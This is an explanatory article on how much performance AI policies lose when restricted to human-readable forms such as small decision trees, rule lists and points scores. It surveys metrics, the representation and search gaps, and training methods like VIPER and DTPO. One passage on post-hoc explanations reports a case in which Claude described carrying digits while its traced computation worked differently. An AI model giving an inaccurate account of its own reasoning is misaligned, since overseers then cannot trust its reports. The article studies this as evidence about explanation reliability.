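# The Performance Cost of Requiring AI Policies to Be Readable by Humans

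## Policies a person can read, and why anyone would require them

In machine learning, a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions based on what it observes. Thermostats, chess programs, walking robots and a bank's software for granting loans all have policies. Engineers can write policies by hand, but for difficult tasks the strongest ones are now mostly neural networks, whose behaviour depends on thousands or even billions of numbers set during training. A person can run such a network and watch what it does, but it is much harder to read the network and work out what it will do in a case nobody has tried.

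Some researchers train policies in an auditable form, one that a person can read and check directly, such as a small decision tree, a short program, a list of rules or a score that adds up a few points. This restriction may make the policy worse at its task, and that loss is the performance cost. Whether it's reasonable to require readable policies depends on how large that cost is.

### States, actions and rewards

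A home heating controller, for example, might read the room temperature and an occupancy sensor every 15 minutes. Those two readings are the state. The controller then takes one of two actions, heating on or heating off. A single number, the reward, scores each step. The owner might set it at −1 for each step when someone is home and cold, with a further −0.2 for each step when the boiler runs.

*Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) defines a policy as a function that assigns an action to every state. The full problem, called a Markov decision process, also needs a starting point and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. In the house, the transition function covers how fast the rooms warm up and cool down, and when people come and go.

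A policy's return is the total reward it collects, often with later rewards discounted. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. With γ at 0 only the immediate reward counts, and the best heating controller would never heat, because the bill comes before the warmth.

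Such tasks are hard because there is a delay between an action and its benefit. Suppose the family comes home at six to a cold house that needs an hour of heating. A policy that switches the boiler on when they walk in receives four rewards of −1.2, or −4.8 in all. One that switches it on at five receives four rewards of −0.2, or −0.8 in all, and the house is warm when they arrive. The second policy needs a clock and one more line in its rule. If the family keeps different hours on Fridays, in school holidays and in bad weather, the rule needs a line for each, and at some point its owner has to choose between keeping the rule short and making it perform better.

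Many decisions about people have no such sequence. A bank that considers a loan sees an application (the state), grants or refuses it (the action), and later records a gain or a loss (the reward). The decision doesn't affect who applies next, so the return is that single reward. This one-step case is called a contextual bandit. Murphy's example is a clinical trial, in which the state is the patient's features and the action is the treatment. No single treatment is best for every patient, so *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) points out that a doctor's performance is naturally compared with the best policy rather than the best action. Much of the research on such decisions is framed in terms of predictions (will this person repay, does this patient have the disease?), but a prediction becomes a policy as soon as somebody attaches an action to it.

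### One policy in four forms

Here is a simple heating policy as a three-line program:

```
if nobody is at home:            heating off
else if the room is below 19 °C: heating on
else:                            heating off
```

As a decision tree with two splits, which a person reads from the top, following one branch at each question:

```
Is anyone at home?
├─ no  → heating off
└─ yes → Is the room below 19 °C?
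         ├─ yes → heating on
         └─ no  → heating off
```

As a points score:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Somebody is at home | 1 |
| The room is below 19 °C | 1 |
| **Heating on if the total is** | **2** |

And as a small neural network, where t is the temperature in degrees Celsius and p is 1 if somebody is at home and 0 if not:

```
h1 = max(0, −0.5·t + 20·p − 4)
h2 = max(0,  0.3·t −  2·p + 1.3)
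heating on if h1 − 1.3·h2 is above 0
```

With somebody at home and the room at 17 °C, h1 is 7.5 and h2 is 4.4, so the last line gives 1.78 and the heating turns on. The network agrees with the other three forms at any temperature a house normally reaches, but unlike them it also turns the heating on when the house is empty and colder than −8 °C. The owner might welcome this, but nobody requested it, and to notice it a reader has to work out the temperatures at which each of the two max terms drops to zero. This network has only two hidden units, whereas networks that play video games from screen images commonly have more than a million weights.

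The program above is also a rule list, since a person reads its conditions in order and stops at the first one that holds. Rule lists and scores for real decisions can be nearly as short. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes a rule list that an algorithm learned from criminal records in Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The paper also includes a points score for the same kind of question, with five items, each worth one point or minus one, and a table that converts the total into a risk, from 11.9% at −1 point to 95.3% at 4.

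### What a reader can catch

People ask to read a policy when they suspect that its test score misses something important. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, traces the demand to a mismatch between what a training procedure optimises and what matters once the system is in use. One of Lipton's examples is a model that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, which predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. This was correct in the hospital's data, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively and fewer of them had died. But a policy that used these predictions to decide who gets urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive. Testing the model on more data from the same hospital would not have exposed the problem, but a doctor could spot it by reading the rule that asthma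 lowers risk.

Rudin also argues that readable policies help the people who work alongside them. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, ignores the seriousness of the current charge, which judges are supposed to weigh themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. If they could read the rule, they could see what it leaves out. A shorter rule would also leave less room for typing errors, since COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, more than half of all forms contain at least one error.

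### Readable in itself, or explained afterwards

Another way to meet the demand is to keep the opaque policy and explain it afterwards. Lipton distinguishes readable models, which show how they work, from post-hoc explanations, which draw other information from a model. A post-hoc explanation may be a heat map over an image, a simple formula that imitates the network near one case, or a paragraph of text. This approach is attractive because it leaves the network, and therefore its performance, unchanged. According to Rudin, European data-protection law requires only an explanation of this kind.

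But the explanation is separate from the model and can be wrong about it. Rudin argues that if an explanation matched the original model everywhere, it would be the original model, and nobody would need the opaque version. So it must differ somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the person using it usually can't tell which cases those are.

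Even an explanation that matched every output of a model could misdescribe how the model produced them. For example, a model might predict arrests from age and criminal record without ever seeing a person's race. Age and record are correlated with race in the data Rudin has worked with, so an explanation fitted to the model's predictions could reproduce most of them with a rule about race. A defendant would then be told that the prediction was based on race, although the model had not used it.

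Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested explanations of this sort on game-playing networks, using saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. In the game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. A well-known explanation of how networks play it is that they learn to aim for a tunnel through the wall, and the highlighted tunnel on the maps seems to support this. But when Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks, or the whole scene, the highlight did not carry over to the tunnel's new position, so the network had not learned a general habit of aiming at tunnels. In a second game, Amidar, they altered the score shown on the screen. The network played worse, by amounts that depended on the alteration, but the maps hardly changed.

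These experiments cover two games and one training method, so they can't show that saliency maps always mislead. The same paper's literature survey is perhaps more worrying. It covered 90 papers and found 46 claims about game-playing systems that were based on saliency maps, and researchers had run a further experiment for only three of those claims.

Explanations in words have the same weakness. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when the company's language model Claude added 36 and 59, one path of the computation estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out the last digit, and the two then combined. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from text that people wrote, but learned to do them in some other way. The case also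 shows that after-the-fact methods can be useful, since one that traces the network's internal activity exposed the false account. However, Anthropic estimates that this method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

The same decision tree can be an after-the-fact explanation or the policy itself, depending on whether it runs the system. Suppose an engineer trains a small tree to copy a network's actions, a procedure called distillation. If the network stays in charge and the tree serves only as a guide to it, the tree is an explanation, and it is wrong wherever the two differ. If the tree replaces the network, it is the policy, so it describes exactly what the system does. Any performance lost where its actions differ from the network's then shows up as a lower return.

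### Following one decision, reading the whole policy

To decide whether a model is readable enough, Lipton starts with simulatability, which is how easily a person can work out by hand what the model will do. The term can refer either to following the calculation for a single case through to the answer or to reading the entire model and holding it in mind.

Following one decision can be much easier than understanding the whole policy. If a decision tree reaches every answer in ten questions, a person can easily follow one case, but the whole tree may contain 1,023 questions, and hardly anyone could read it and say what it does overall. An ordinary neural network uses every weight in every calculation, so following one case gets harder as the network grows. Lipton concludes that no type of model is inherently readable, since a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than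 a compact network.

The sense that matters depends on the reader. A patient who wants to know why a clinic refused a treatment needs to follow one decision, while an inspector who must rule out a dangerous action in every possible state needs to understand the whole policy. Some definitions require both. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls a model simulatable if a person can inspect all of it and calculate its output for a given input, so the paper limits the depth of its standard trees.

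Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, measured the two senses by proxy. They used the time a computer needs to produce one action as a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it. To make the comparison fair, they first rewrote every policy as plain step-by-step Python, without library calls that would hide the arithmetic. Without that step, policies of the same type scored almost alike even when one had far more parameters than another.

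Seconds and bytes are only substitutes for a human reader, and Kohler and colleagues accept that the field has no agreed definition of interpretability. One of their examples, a policy for Mountain Car, shows what these measurements leave out. In this standard exercise, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The policy computes three sums from the car's position and velocity, the first being 0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575, and takes the action with the largest sum. The policy is tiny and anyone with a calculator can follow it, but few people could tell from those coefficients how the car will get out of the valley.

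The inputs also need to mean something to the reader. Lipton treats this as a separate requirement called decomposability, which says that each input, parameter and step should have its own plain description. The heating tree would be useless to its owner if it tested whether "feature 7" was below 0.31.

### Whether readability costs accuracy

The common view is that requiring policies to be readable reduces their performance. A funding announcement for research on explainable AI from DARPA, the American defence research agency, included a chart showing more accurate methods as harder to explain. Rudin wrote that every recent review of the subject she knew of assumed some such trade-off.

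Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, and objects that the chart used to illustrate it has no units on its axes and no data behind it. She claims that simple models often do about as well as complicated ones when the data come as a table of meaningful quantities, as they usually do in criminal justice, credit and much of medicine. In years of applied work, she says, she hadn't met a high-stakes decision that needed an opaque model. She grants that good readable models can be laborious to build and computationally hard to find. But she argues that the belief in a trade-off sustains itself, because researchers who expect a readable model to perform worse never seriously try to make one.

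Lipton worries instead that a hospital might choose a transparent model because doctors will trust it, and so give up a more accurate one that would have done more for patients. He doesn't say this is the usual case, but he says anyone who gives up predictive power should be sure they have a better reason than an institution's distrust of new methods.

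## How the performance cost is defined and measured

The DARPA chart that Rudin objected to had no units on either axis. Drawing it properly takes one number for the performance that a readable policy gives up and another for how readable the policy is. To get the first number, researchers run three policies on the same task: the auditable one, a comparator (an unrestricted policy, usually a neural network) and a policy that picks its actions at random. If J is a policy's average return, the performance cost is

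cost = (J_comparator − J_auditable) / (J_comparator − J_random)

A performance cost of 0 means the readable policy does as well as the comparator, and a cost of 1 means it does no better than random play. Some papers instead report a normalised return, where random play scores 0 and the comparator scores 1. The performance cost is one minus the normalised return.

The formula includes random play because raw returns have no natural zero. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, trained decision trees to copy neural networks on standard control tasks. In one task, Pendulum, the controller has to balance a rod and loses points whenever the rod isn't upright. The network averaged −174 and the tree −207. Dividing the tree's return by the network's gives 119%, even though the tree did worse.

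### A grid with four cells

Kohler and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on decision trees, use a task small enough to work out by hand. An agent starts in any cell of a two-by-two grid with equal probability and can move right, left, up or down. If it moves into a wall, it stays where it is. The goal is the bottom right cell. Once there, the agent can't leave, and it collects a reward of 1 at every step. The discount factor is 0.99. These are the best moves:

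```
→  ↓
→  ★
```

An agent that starts at the goal collects 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Starting one step away delays every reward by one step, which reduces the total to 99. Starting in the top left corner, two steps away, reduces it to 98.01. The average over the four starting positions is (100 + 99 + 99 + 98.01)/4 = 99.0025.

A tree with a single split can go right in the left column and down in the right column. This tree achieves the optimal return, so its performance cost is zero.

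A tree with no split chooses the same move everywhere. An agent that always goes right collects 100 if it starts at the goal and 99 if it starts in the cell beside it. If it starts in the top row, it gets stuck against the right-hand wall and collects nothing. The average is 199/4 = 49.75. Always going down does equally well, and the other two moves do worse.

The tree with no split therefore loses about 49.25. To turn this into a normalised cost we need the return of random play. Call the value of a cell beside the goal a, and the value of the far corner b. Half of all random moves hit a wall, so

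a = 0.99 (¼ · 100 + ¼ · b + ½ · a)
b = 0.99 (½ · a + ½ · b)

which gives a = 94.32 and b = 92.45. With the goal's own 100, the four cells average 95.27. Random play does this well because it soon stumbles into the goal and then stays there. The normalised cost of the tree with no split is 49.25/(99.00 − 95.27), or about 13.2, so it is far worse than random.

Suppose instead that the agent can leave the goal. Neither tree's score changes, because under both trees the agent keeps pushing against a wall once it arrives. But an agent moving at random now wanders away from the goal, spends a quarter of its time there and averages 25. The performance cost drops to 49.25/(99.00 − 25), or 0.67.

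| Policy | Average return | Cost if the agent can't leave the goal | Cost if it can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with one split | 99.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Tree with no split | 49.75 | 13.2 | 0.67 |
| Random play | 95.27 or 25 | 1 | 1 |

The trees lost the same amount of reward in both versions, so a paper that reports a normalised cost should also report the returns used to calculate it.

### Representation gap and search gap

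A readable policy can lose because its form has no room for a good policy, or because the training method failed to find one that does fit. If J_best is the return of the best policy the form allows, then

J_comparator − J_auditable = (J_comparator − J_best) + (J_best − J_auditable)

The first bracket is the representation gap and the second is the search gap. Dividing both gaps by J_comparator − J_random splits the normalised cost in the same way.

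For the tree with no split, the whole loss is representation gap, because no tree of that size does better. With one split the representation gap is zero, but training can still go wrong. Suppose an engineer trains the tree to copy an optimal policy that moves left at the goal. That move does no harm when the agent can't leave the goal, but it means the policy uses three different moves, and a tree with one split can use only two. Consider two trees that both go right in the left column, while in the right column one goes down and the other goes left. Each agrees with the teacher in three cells out of four. The first collects 99.00, while the second can send the agent back and forth along the top row and averages 49.75. If every cell counts equally, a method that only counts agreements rates the two trees the same, and Kohler and colleagues found that copying algorithms often miss the better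 tree when the teacher moves left at the goal.

*SPOT* (2025), which describes another method for training trees, calls this problem the imitation gap. The best readable policy may behave differently from the best opaque one, so imitating the opaque one can be counterproductive. The term "representation gap" also has a narrower use. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) credits the term to Qiu and Zhu and uses it for a program's inability to represent its teacher's policy. By this definition, the tree with one split has a gap on the grid even though it can earn all the available reward.

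Separating the two gaps requires knowing J_best, which is unknown for most tasks. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, tried to compute it for 13 small tasks. They wrote the task and the tree together as one optimisation problem. A solver improves the tree while lowering an upper bound on the performance of any tree of that size. When the tree's performance equals the bound, no tree of that size can do better. They allowed at most three questions per decision and compared the results with VIPER, a widely used method that trains a tree to copy a stronger policy.

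In Frozen Lake, one of the tasks, an agent has to cross slippery ice without falling into holes. On the 4×4 version, the best tree has a normalised return of 0.96 and VIPER's tree has 0.67. VIPER's performance cost is therefore 0.33, of which 0.04 is representation gap and 0.29 is search gap. In another task, the right action depends on whether two numbers round to the same value. The best tree matches the optimum and VIPER's reaches 0.34, so the entire performance cost of 0.66 is search gap.

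A measured performance cost is only an upper limit on the cost of the form itself unless there is a proof that no better policy exists in that form. The solver provides no such proof when it runs out of time. On a 12×12 lake, its best tree after two hours scored 0.68 and VIPER's scored 0.19, so at least 0.49 of VIPER's performance cost came from failing to find a better tree. In tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, the solver's tree scored only 0.43 after two hours, while VIPER's scored 0.80. Measured from the solver's tree alone, the performance cost of readability would be 0.57, but a tree of the same size can reduce it to 0.20.

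### Costs below zero

The representation gap can be negative if the comparator is not optimal, but the search gap can't be, because no policy in a given form beats the best one in that form. In LunarLander, where the policy has to land a spacecraft, Ringer and Tokic's network averaged 149, while a tree trained to copy it averaged 233. The network was a poor comparator, since the usual threshold for counting this task as solved is 200. Ringer and Tokic suggest that it was overfitted and that its simpler copy generalised better, which may be right. In HalfCheetah, where the policy controls a simulated running robot, their network did better, averaging 8,898 to the tree's 5,023.

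Mountain Car, the exercise with the underpowered car, also shows how much the measured cost depends on which network the tree is compared with. The car loses a point per step and fails after 200 steps. In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) found that trees with seven or more levels matched or slightly beat their network, which averaged −154. But Ringer and Tokic's network averaged −101 on the same exercise, and their tree −102. If random play scores −200, the same as a car that never gets out of the valley, a tree that averages −154 has a cost of 0 against the first network and 0.54 against the second.

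A negative cost shows that the tree could replace that particular network without losing performance, which may be all the network's owner needs to know. But it isn't evidence that making policies readable improves them.

### Accuracy, computing power, time and labour

For one-step decisions about people, researchers usually give the performance cost in percentage points of accuracy. If an opaque model correctly predicts repayment for 80% of applicants and a points score does so for 78%, the cost is two points. If half of all applicants repay, guessing is right 50% of the time. The opaque model beats guessing by 30 points, so the normalised cost is 2/30, or about 0.07. Accuracy is the return in a task where a right prediction earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. It therefore counts a missed tumour and a false alarm equally unless researchers weight them differently.

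Papers on distillation also report how often the copy chooses the same action as its teacher. This percentage looks like accuracy, but it does not measure how well the copy performs. On the four-cell grid, two trees with 75% agreement had returns of 99.00 and 49.75. In a car-racing game, Dahlin and colleagues found that copies that agreed with the network in up to about 60% of cases were essentially unusable.

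Another approach is to set a performance target and measure how much more computation the readable form needs to reach it. If a readable model matches an opaque one only after ten times as much computation, the performance cost is a factor of ten. This measure suits language models, whose performance tends to improve with the computation spent on them, and a developer can convert it into money. But the factor exists only if the readable form can reach the target. If there is a representation gap at a given size, more training cannot close it, and the policy has to be larger.

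Training time can affect the measured performance cost just as much. In one of Vos and Verwer's tasks, a shop decides each day how many items to order. Their solver's tree had an average normalised return of 0.37 after five minutes and reached 1.00 within two hours, so the measured cost fell from 0.63 to zero. But even two hours was not enough for the solver to prove that it had the best tree for the 144-cell lake, though it needed only two seconds for the 16-cell lake. The solver also needs a full description of the task, including every transition probability, whereas VIPER can learn from a simulator.

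Labour can count for or against readable policies. Rudin grants that readable models can be laborious to build, but Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026) point out in *dtControl 2+ε* that engineers can't sensibly maintain or certify controllers they don't understand. A fair estimate would include the hours people spend checking and repairing the system over its whole life, which could favour the readable policy even if it took longer to build.

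### Measuring how readable a policy is

The simplest measures for the other axis of the chart are counts, such as the nodes or leaves of a tree, the lines of a program, or the parameters of a network. Counts work reasonably well for comparing policies of the same form but poorly for comparing policies of different forms. In Mountain Car, Dahlin and colleagues compared ordinary trees with "soft" trees, in which every question weighs all the inputs together and the answer is a probability. An ordinary tree with seven levels had 330 parameters, and the best soft tree had 190. The soft tree is simpler by this count, but each of its questions is much harder to read.

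The proxies that Kohler and colleagues used in their 2025 study, the time to compute one action and the size in bytes, apply to any form. However, they depend on how somebody has written the policy down. A script commonly runs a trained policy with a line like this:

```
action = policy.predict(state)
```

The line of code that runs a policy is the same for a three-question tree and a large network, because a library does the work. The time it takes depends partly on the programming, because a network may run on fast array operations or a graphics chip while a rule list runs one step at a time. Kohler and colleagues criticise earlier comparisons for ignoring this, so they rewrote every policy as step-by-step Python, which they call "unfolding".

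The heating policies from the previous section are already unfolded. The tree reaches a decision after one or two comparisons. The network always takes 13 operations: five for each of its two hidden units, two to combine them, and one to compare the result with zero.

Even after unfolding, the two proxies can rank policies differently. Kohler and colleagues found trees more readable than networks when measured by computing time. When measured by size, a network could rank as more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters, because size counts every branch of the tree and not just the one in use. If a program has a loop whose number of repetitions depends on the state, its unfolded length varies from step to step, so it has no fixed size.

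None of these measures can show whether people understand the contents. Ringer and Tokic, who count leaves, acknowledge that a larger tree with clear inputs may be easier to read than a smaller one with obscure inputs. Finding out requires experiments with human readers.

### A curve instead of a single number

A policy of a given form can usually be made simpler or more complicated, and the performance cost varies accordingly. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) therefore defines the price as a curve, the Pareto front, which shows the best accuracy attainable at each level of interpretability. Vos and Verwer's results come close to such a curve. The table gives the normalised return of the best tree their solver found in two hours.

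| Task | 1 question per decision | 2 questions | 3 questions | 4 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robot in a 5×5×5 space | 0.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, 4×4 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, 12×12 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | −0.36 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

A paper that tested only trees with two questions would report a performance cost of 0.94 for the robot, but a third question removes it. In blackjack, one question is nearly enough to remove the cost. On the larger lake, each extra question helps, but trees with four questions are still well short of the optimum. An inspector deciding how large a tree to accept needs to know which of these cases applies.

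Kinská and colleagues instead let the user set an allowed loss, ε, and their software builds a small tree guaranteed to stay within it. In their example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and every move has a 10% chance of sending it downhill instead. A tree for the optimal controller has 33 nodes. Leaving out choices that don't matter, such as those for places the robot never visits, cuts this to 21 nodes with no loss. If the user accepts a loss of 0.001 in the probability of success, a five-node tree is enough, and it sends the robot up to the top edge, then right, then down.

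Measured performance often doesn't fall steadily as a tree shrinks. Ringer and Tokic pruned a tree for a version of LunarLander with continuous controls. It had 90% of the network's return with 1,024 leaves, 62% with 126, and 78% with 32. Some of this dip may be chance, because scores varied widely between runs. At 126 leaves, they varied by around 150 points, and the average was 164. Still, a researcher who had stopped pruning at 126 leaves would have concluded that small trees do badly on this task.

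### Choices that distort the result

If the unreadable policy used for comparison is weak, the cost of readability looks too small, and a policy can be weak because it was given the wrong inputs. One example comes from Karel, a family of puzzles in which an agent moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. Earlier work had found that programs trained on small grids still worked on 100×100 grids, while neural networks failed. But the programs could sense only the cells next to the agent, and one of the networks had received the entire grid. When Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same local view as the programs, along with its own last action, it did at least as well as the programs in all five puzzles, on both small and large grids.

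The measured cost also depends on how well each model is tuned. Another network in the earlier Karel work had the local view but also a more complicated memory that is harder to train. On a stair-climbing puzzle, it scored 0.13 out of 1 even on the small grids it had trained on, while Rajabpour and colleagues' simpler network scored 1.00. Researchers can instead bias the comparison against the readable model by neglecting it, as Rudin complains.

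For Atari games, Kohler and colleagues replaced the screen image with a list of objects and their positions, which for Pong is only 20 numbers. All their simplified policies, including the small networks, received this list, so the comparison between forms of policy is fair. But an auditor who reads such a policy still has to trust the software that finds the objects.

The same training method can produce very different policies from different random starting points, or seeds, so the result depends on which policies a paper reports. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 programs and 15 networks to drive a car out of a parking space, then tested each in 100 tighter spaces. Two of the programs succeeded every time and none of the networks did, so reporting only the best run would favour programs. On average, though, the networks succeeded in 18% of the tests and the programs in 16%. Kohler and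 colleagues chose the best policy of each type and ran it again on 100 new episodes. Retesting removes the advantage a policy gained from luck in the first test, but the result still describes the best of many training runs, and a user who trains once shouldn't expect to match it.

The measured performance cost can also be low because the tasks are easy. When Kinská and colleagues allowed a loss of 0.01, nearly half of their benchmark tasks needed only a one-node tree, which ranks the same action first in every state. A low cost on such tasks is weak evidence that the cost would be low on harder ones.

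Whether readability lowers or raises performance can depend on the test environment. In a car-racing simulator, earlier researchers had found that networks drove a lap of their training track in 54 seconds and programs in 61, but on two unfamiliar tracks the programs finished and the networks crashed. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs coped with new tracks because they drove more slowly, so the team trained new networks with half the reward for speed. Only 13 of 30 learned the training track, and they took 77 seconds a lap, but most of those 13 also completed the unfamiliar tracks. The team conjectures that the programs would have crashed as well if their training had made them as fast as the original networks.

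## Small decision trees

Researchers usually make a small decision tree by training a neural network first and then fitting a tree to its actions. They can also train the tree directly on the task's rewards. Both methods often miss trees of the same size that would have performed better, so part of the performance loss that papers report for trees comes from the training methods.

### Copying a network

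The obvious way to copy a network is to record the states it encounters and the actions it takes, then fit a tree to the record. Tree-fitting algorithms, such as the widely used CART, find the question that best separates the recorded actions, split the record by the answer, and repeat this on each half. But a network that balances a pole well keeps it nearly upright, so the record contains no states in which the pole leans far. The tree balances the pole slightly less well, so the pole leans further and the tree has to choose actions in states that its training data didn't cover.

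An older method called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") deals with this by letting the tree act and recording what the network would have done in the states the tree reaches. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, added weights to DAgger and called the result VIPER. It works like this:

1. Train a network, and with it an estimate of the return that follows each action in each state.
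2. Let the network play a few episodes, and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
3. Draw a sample from the record in which states appear more often the more a wrong action there could cost. Fit a tree to the sample.
4. Let the tree play, and record the states it visits. Label each state with the action the network would have taken, and add it to the record.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a fixed number of rounds, and keep the best tree.

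The weight of a state s in step 3 is

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the return if the network acts from s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the return if the first action is a and the network takes over after that. If the best action in a state leads to a return of 100 and the worst to 98, the weight is 2. If the worst action drops the pole and ends the episode with nothing, the weight is 100, so that state is 50 times as likely to enter the sample.

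Bastani and colleagues use the example of a corridor to show why the weights matter. The network moves left and turns off at one cell, where it collects the largest reward. A slightly smaller reward lies at the right-hand end. A policy that always goes left takes the same action as the network everywhere except at the turning, but it earns nothing. Always going right earns nearly the largest reward, even though it differs from the network's choice almost everywhere.

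The weights made trees much smaller. For the video game Pong, Bastani and colleagues replaced the screen image with seven numbers about the ball and the paddle. Both DAgger and VIPER produced trees that won all 21 points, but DAgger's had 7,967 nodes and VIPER's had 769. A VIPER tree about a sixth of that size, with 127 nodes, scored 20. In cart-pole, the pole-balancing exercise, a tree with a single question got a perfect score. Controlling a simulated running robot was harder, and a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network.

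A tree with 9,757 nodes is too large for a person to read, but Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that software could check, and size matters less for that. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person can always list the conditions that led a deep tree to a particular action, but can't work through such a tree by hand. Engineers who want a readable tree have to limit its size in advance or, as Ringer and Tokic do, prune it afterwards.

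A size limit makes it harder to copy a neural network with a decision tree, because the few questions it allows must be chosen well. Vos and Verwer (2023) found that VIPER's small trees waste questions on states that the tree never reaches. The network may also behave in ways that take many questions to reproduce but don't increase its reward.

VIPER's weights should filter out some of these habits. On the four-cell grid, where the agent can't leave the goal, all four moves at the goal are worth 100, so the weight there is zero. In the cells beside the goal, it is about 2. With exact values, VIPER would therefore ignore whatever its teacher does at the goal. But Kohler and colleagues (2026) used values that a program had learned in 10,000 steps. VIPER almost always found the best one-split tree when the teacher broke ties between equally good moves at random, but less often when the teacher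 broke them in a fixed order. Presumably the learned values differed a little between moves that are equally good.

### Training the tree on rewards

To train a network, the training program works out how the return would change if each weight were slightly larger or smaller, then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that improves the return. This doesn't work for a tree, because its decisions don't change gradually. Moving the heating tree's threshold from 19 °C to 19.01 °C probably changes no decisions, while replacing the temperature test with a test of the time of day changes many at once.

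One solution is to soften the questions during training. A soft tree, also called a differentiable tree, replaces "is the room below 19 °C?" with a probability such as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(19 − t))

At 17 °C this gives a 0.88 probability of heating, and at 18.5 °C it gives 0.62. The tree follows both branches and averages their outputs, weighted by these probabilities, so a small shift in the threshold changes the output only slightly. After training, the engineer hardens the tree by turning each probability back into a yes or a no. *SPLIT-PO* (Hellouin de Menibus, 2025) explains that this often hurts performance because training optimised the soft tree, and the hard one behaves differently. At 18.5 °C, for example, the soft tree gives heating a weight of 62%, while the hard tree always chooses heating.

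*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2025) presents SYMPOL, a method that avoids the conversion. The tree always acts with hard questions, and the program treats them as soft only when it calculates the adjustments, so the engineer ends up with the same policy that was trained. Training is still unstable, because a new question at the top sends many states down different branches. Marton and colleagues compensate by collecting more experience between updates as training goes on, eventually 128 times as much as at the start.

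DTPO, from Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, never adjusts a tree at all. It grows a new one each time:

1. Start with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability.
2. Run the current tree for 10,000 steps, and estimate whether each action turned out better or worse than expected.
3. For every state visited, raise the probability of the actions that did better and lower that of the others.
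4. Fit a fresh tree to the new probabilities, and keep it if it scores better on the same data.
5. After 1,500 rounds of this, return the best tree found, with each leaf fixed to its most probable action.

Both SYMPOL and DTPO use a neural network to estimate future reward during training. The finished policy doesn't include this network, so an auditor doesn't have to read it.

### Sixteen leaves against a network

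Vos and Verwer compared DTPO and VIPER with two standard ways of training networks on 17 tasks. They allowed each tree at most 16 leaves and trained every policy from three random seeds. In four tasks, the better of the two trees beat the better of the two networks, but never by more than about one standard error. One of the four was cart-pole, where the tree averaged 494 out of 500 and the network 493. Marton and colleagues' network scored the full 500, so the network that the tree beat was slightly weak.

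Two tasks were ties. In the other 11 the best network was ahead:

| Task | Best tree | Best network | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, starting with the pole hanging down | 444 | 599 | 26% |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random player | 0.86 | 0.98 | 12% |
| Robot in a 3D grid | 49.3 | 53.2 | 7% |
| Traffic lights | 28.2 | 29.8 | 5% |
| Ordering stock for a shop | 9,659 | 10,153 | 5% |
| Repairing computers, second network | 1,727 | 1,784 | 3% |
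| Frozen Lake, 12×12 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 3% |
| Repairing computers, tree-shaped network | 5,412 | 5,506 | 2% |
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | −85 | −66 | 20 points |
| Pendulum with two actions | −207 | −149 | 58 points |
| Blackjack | −23.0 | −22.5 | 0.5 points |

The percentages are shares of the network's raw return, because the paper gives no scores for random play. They understate the loss normalised against a random-play baseline wherever that baseline is above zero, as it probably is in the computer-repair tasks. Most of the gaps are also uncertain because there were only three seeds, and only those in Acrobot, tic-tac-toe and the 3D grid are more than twice their standard error.

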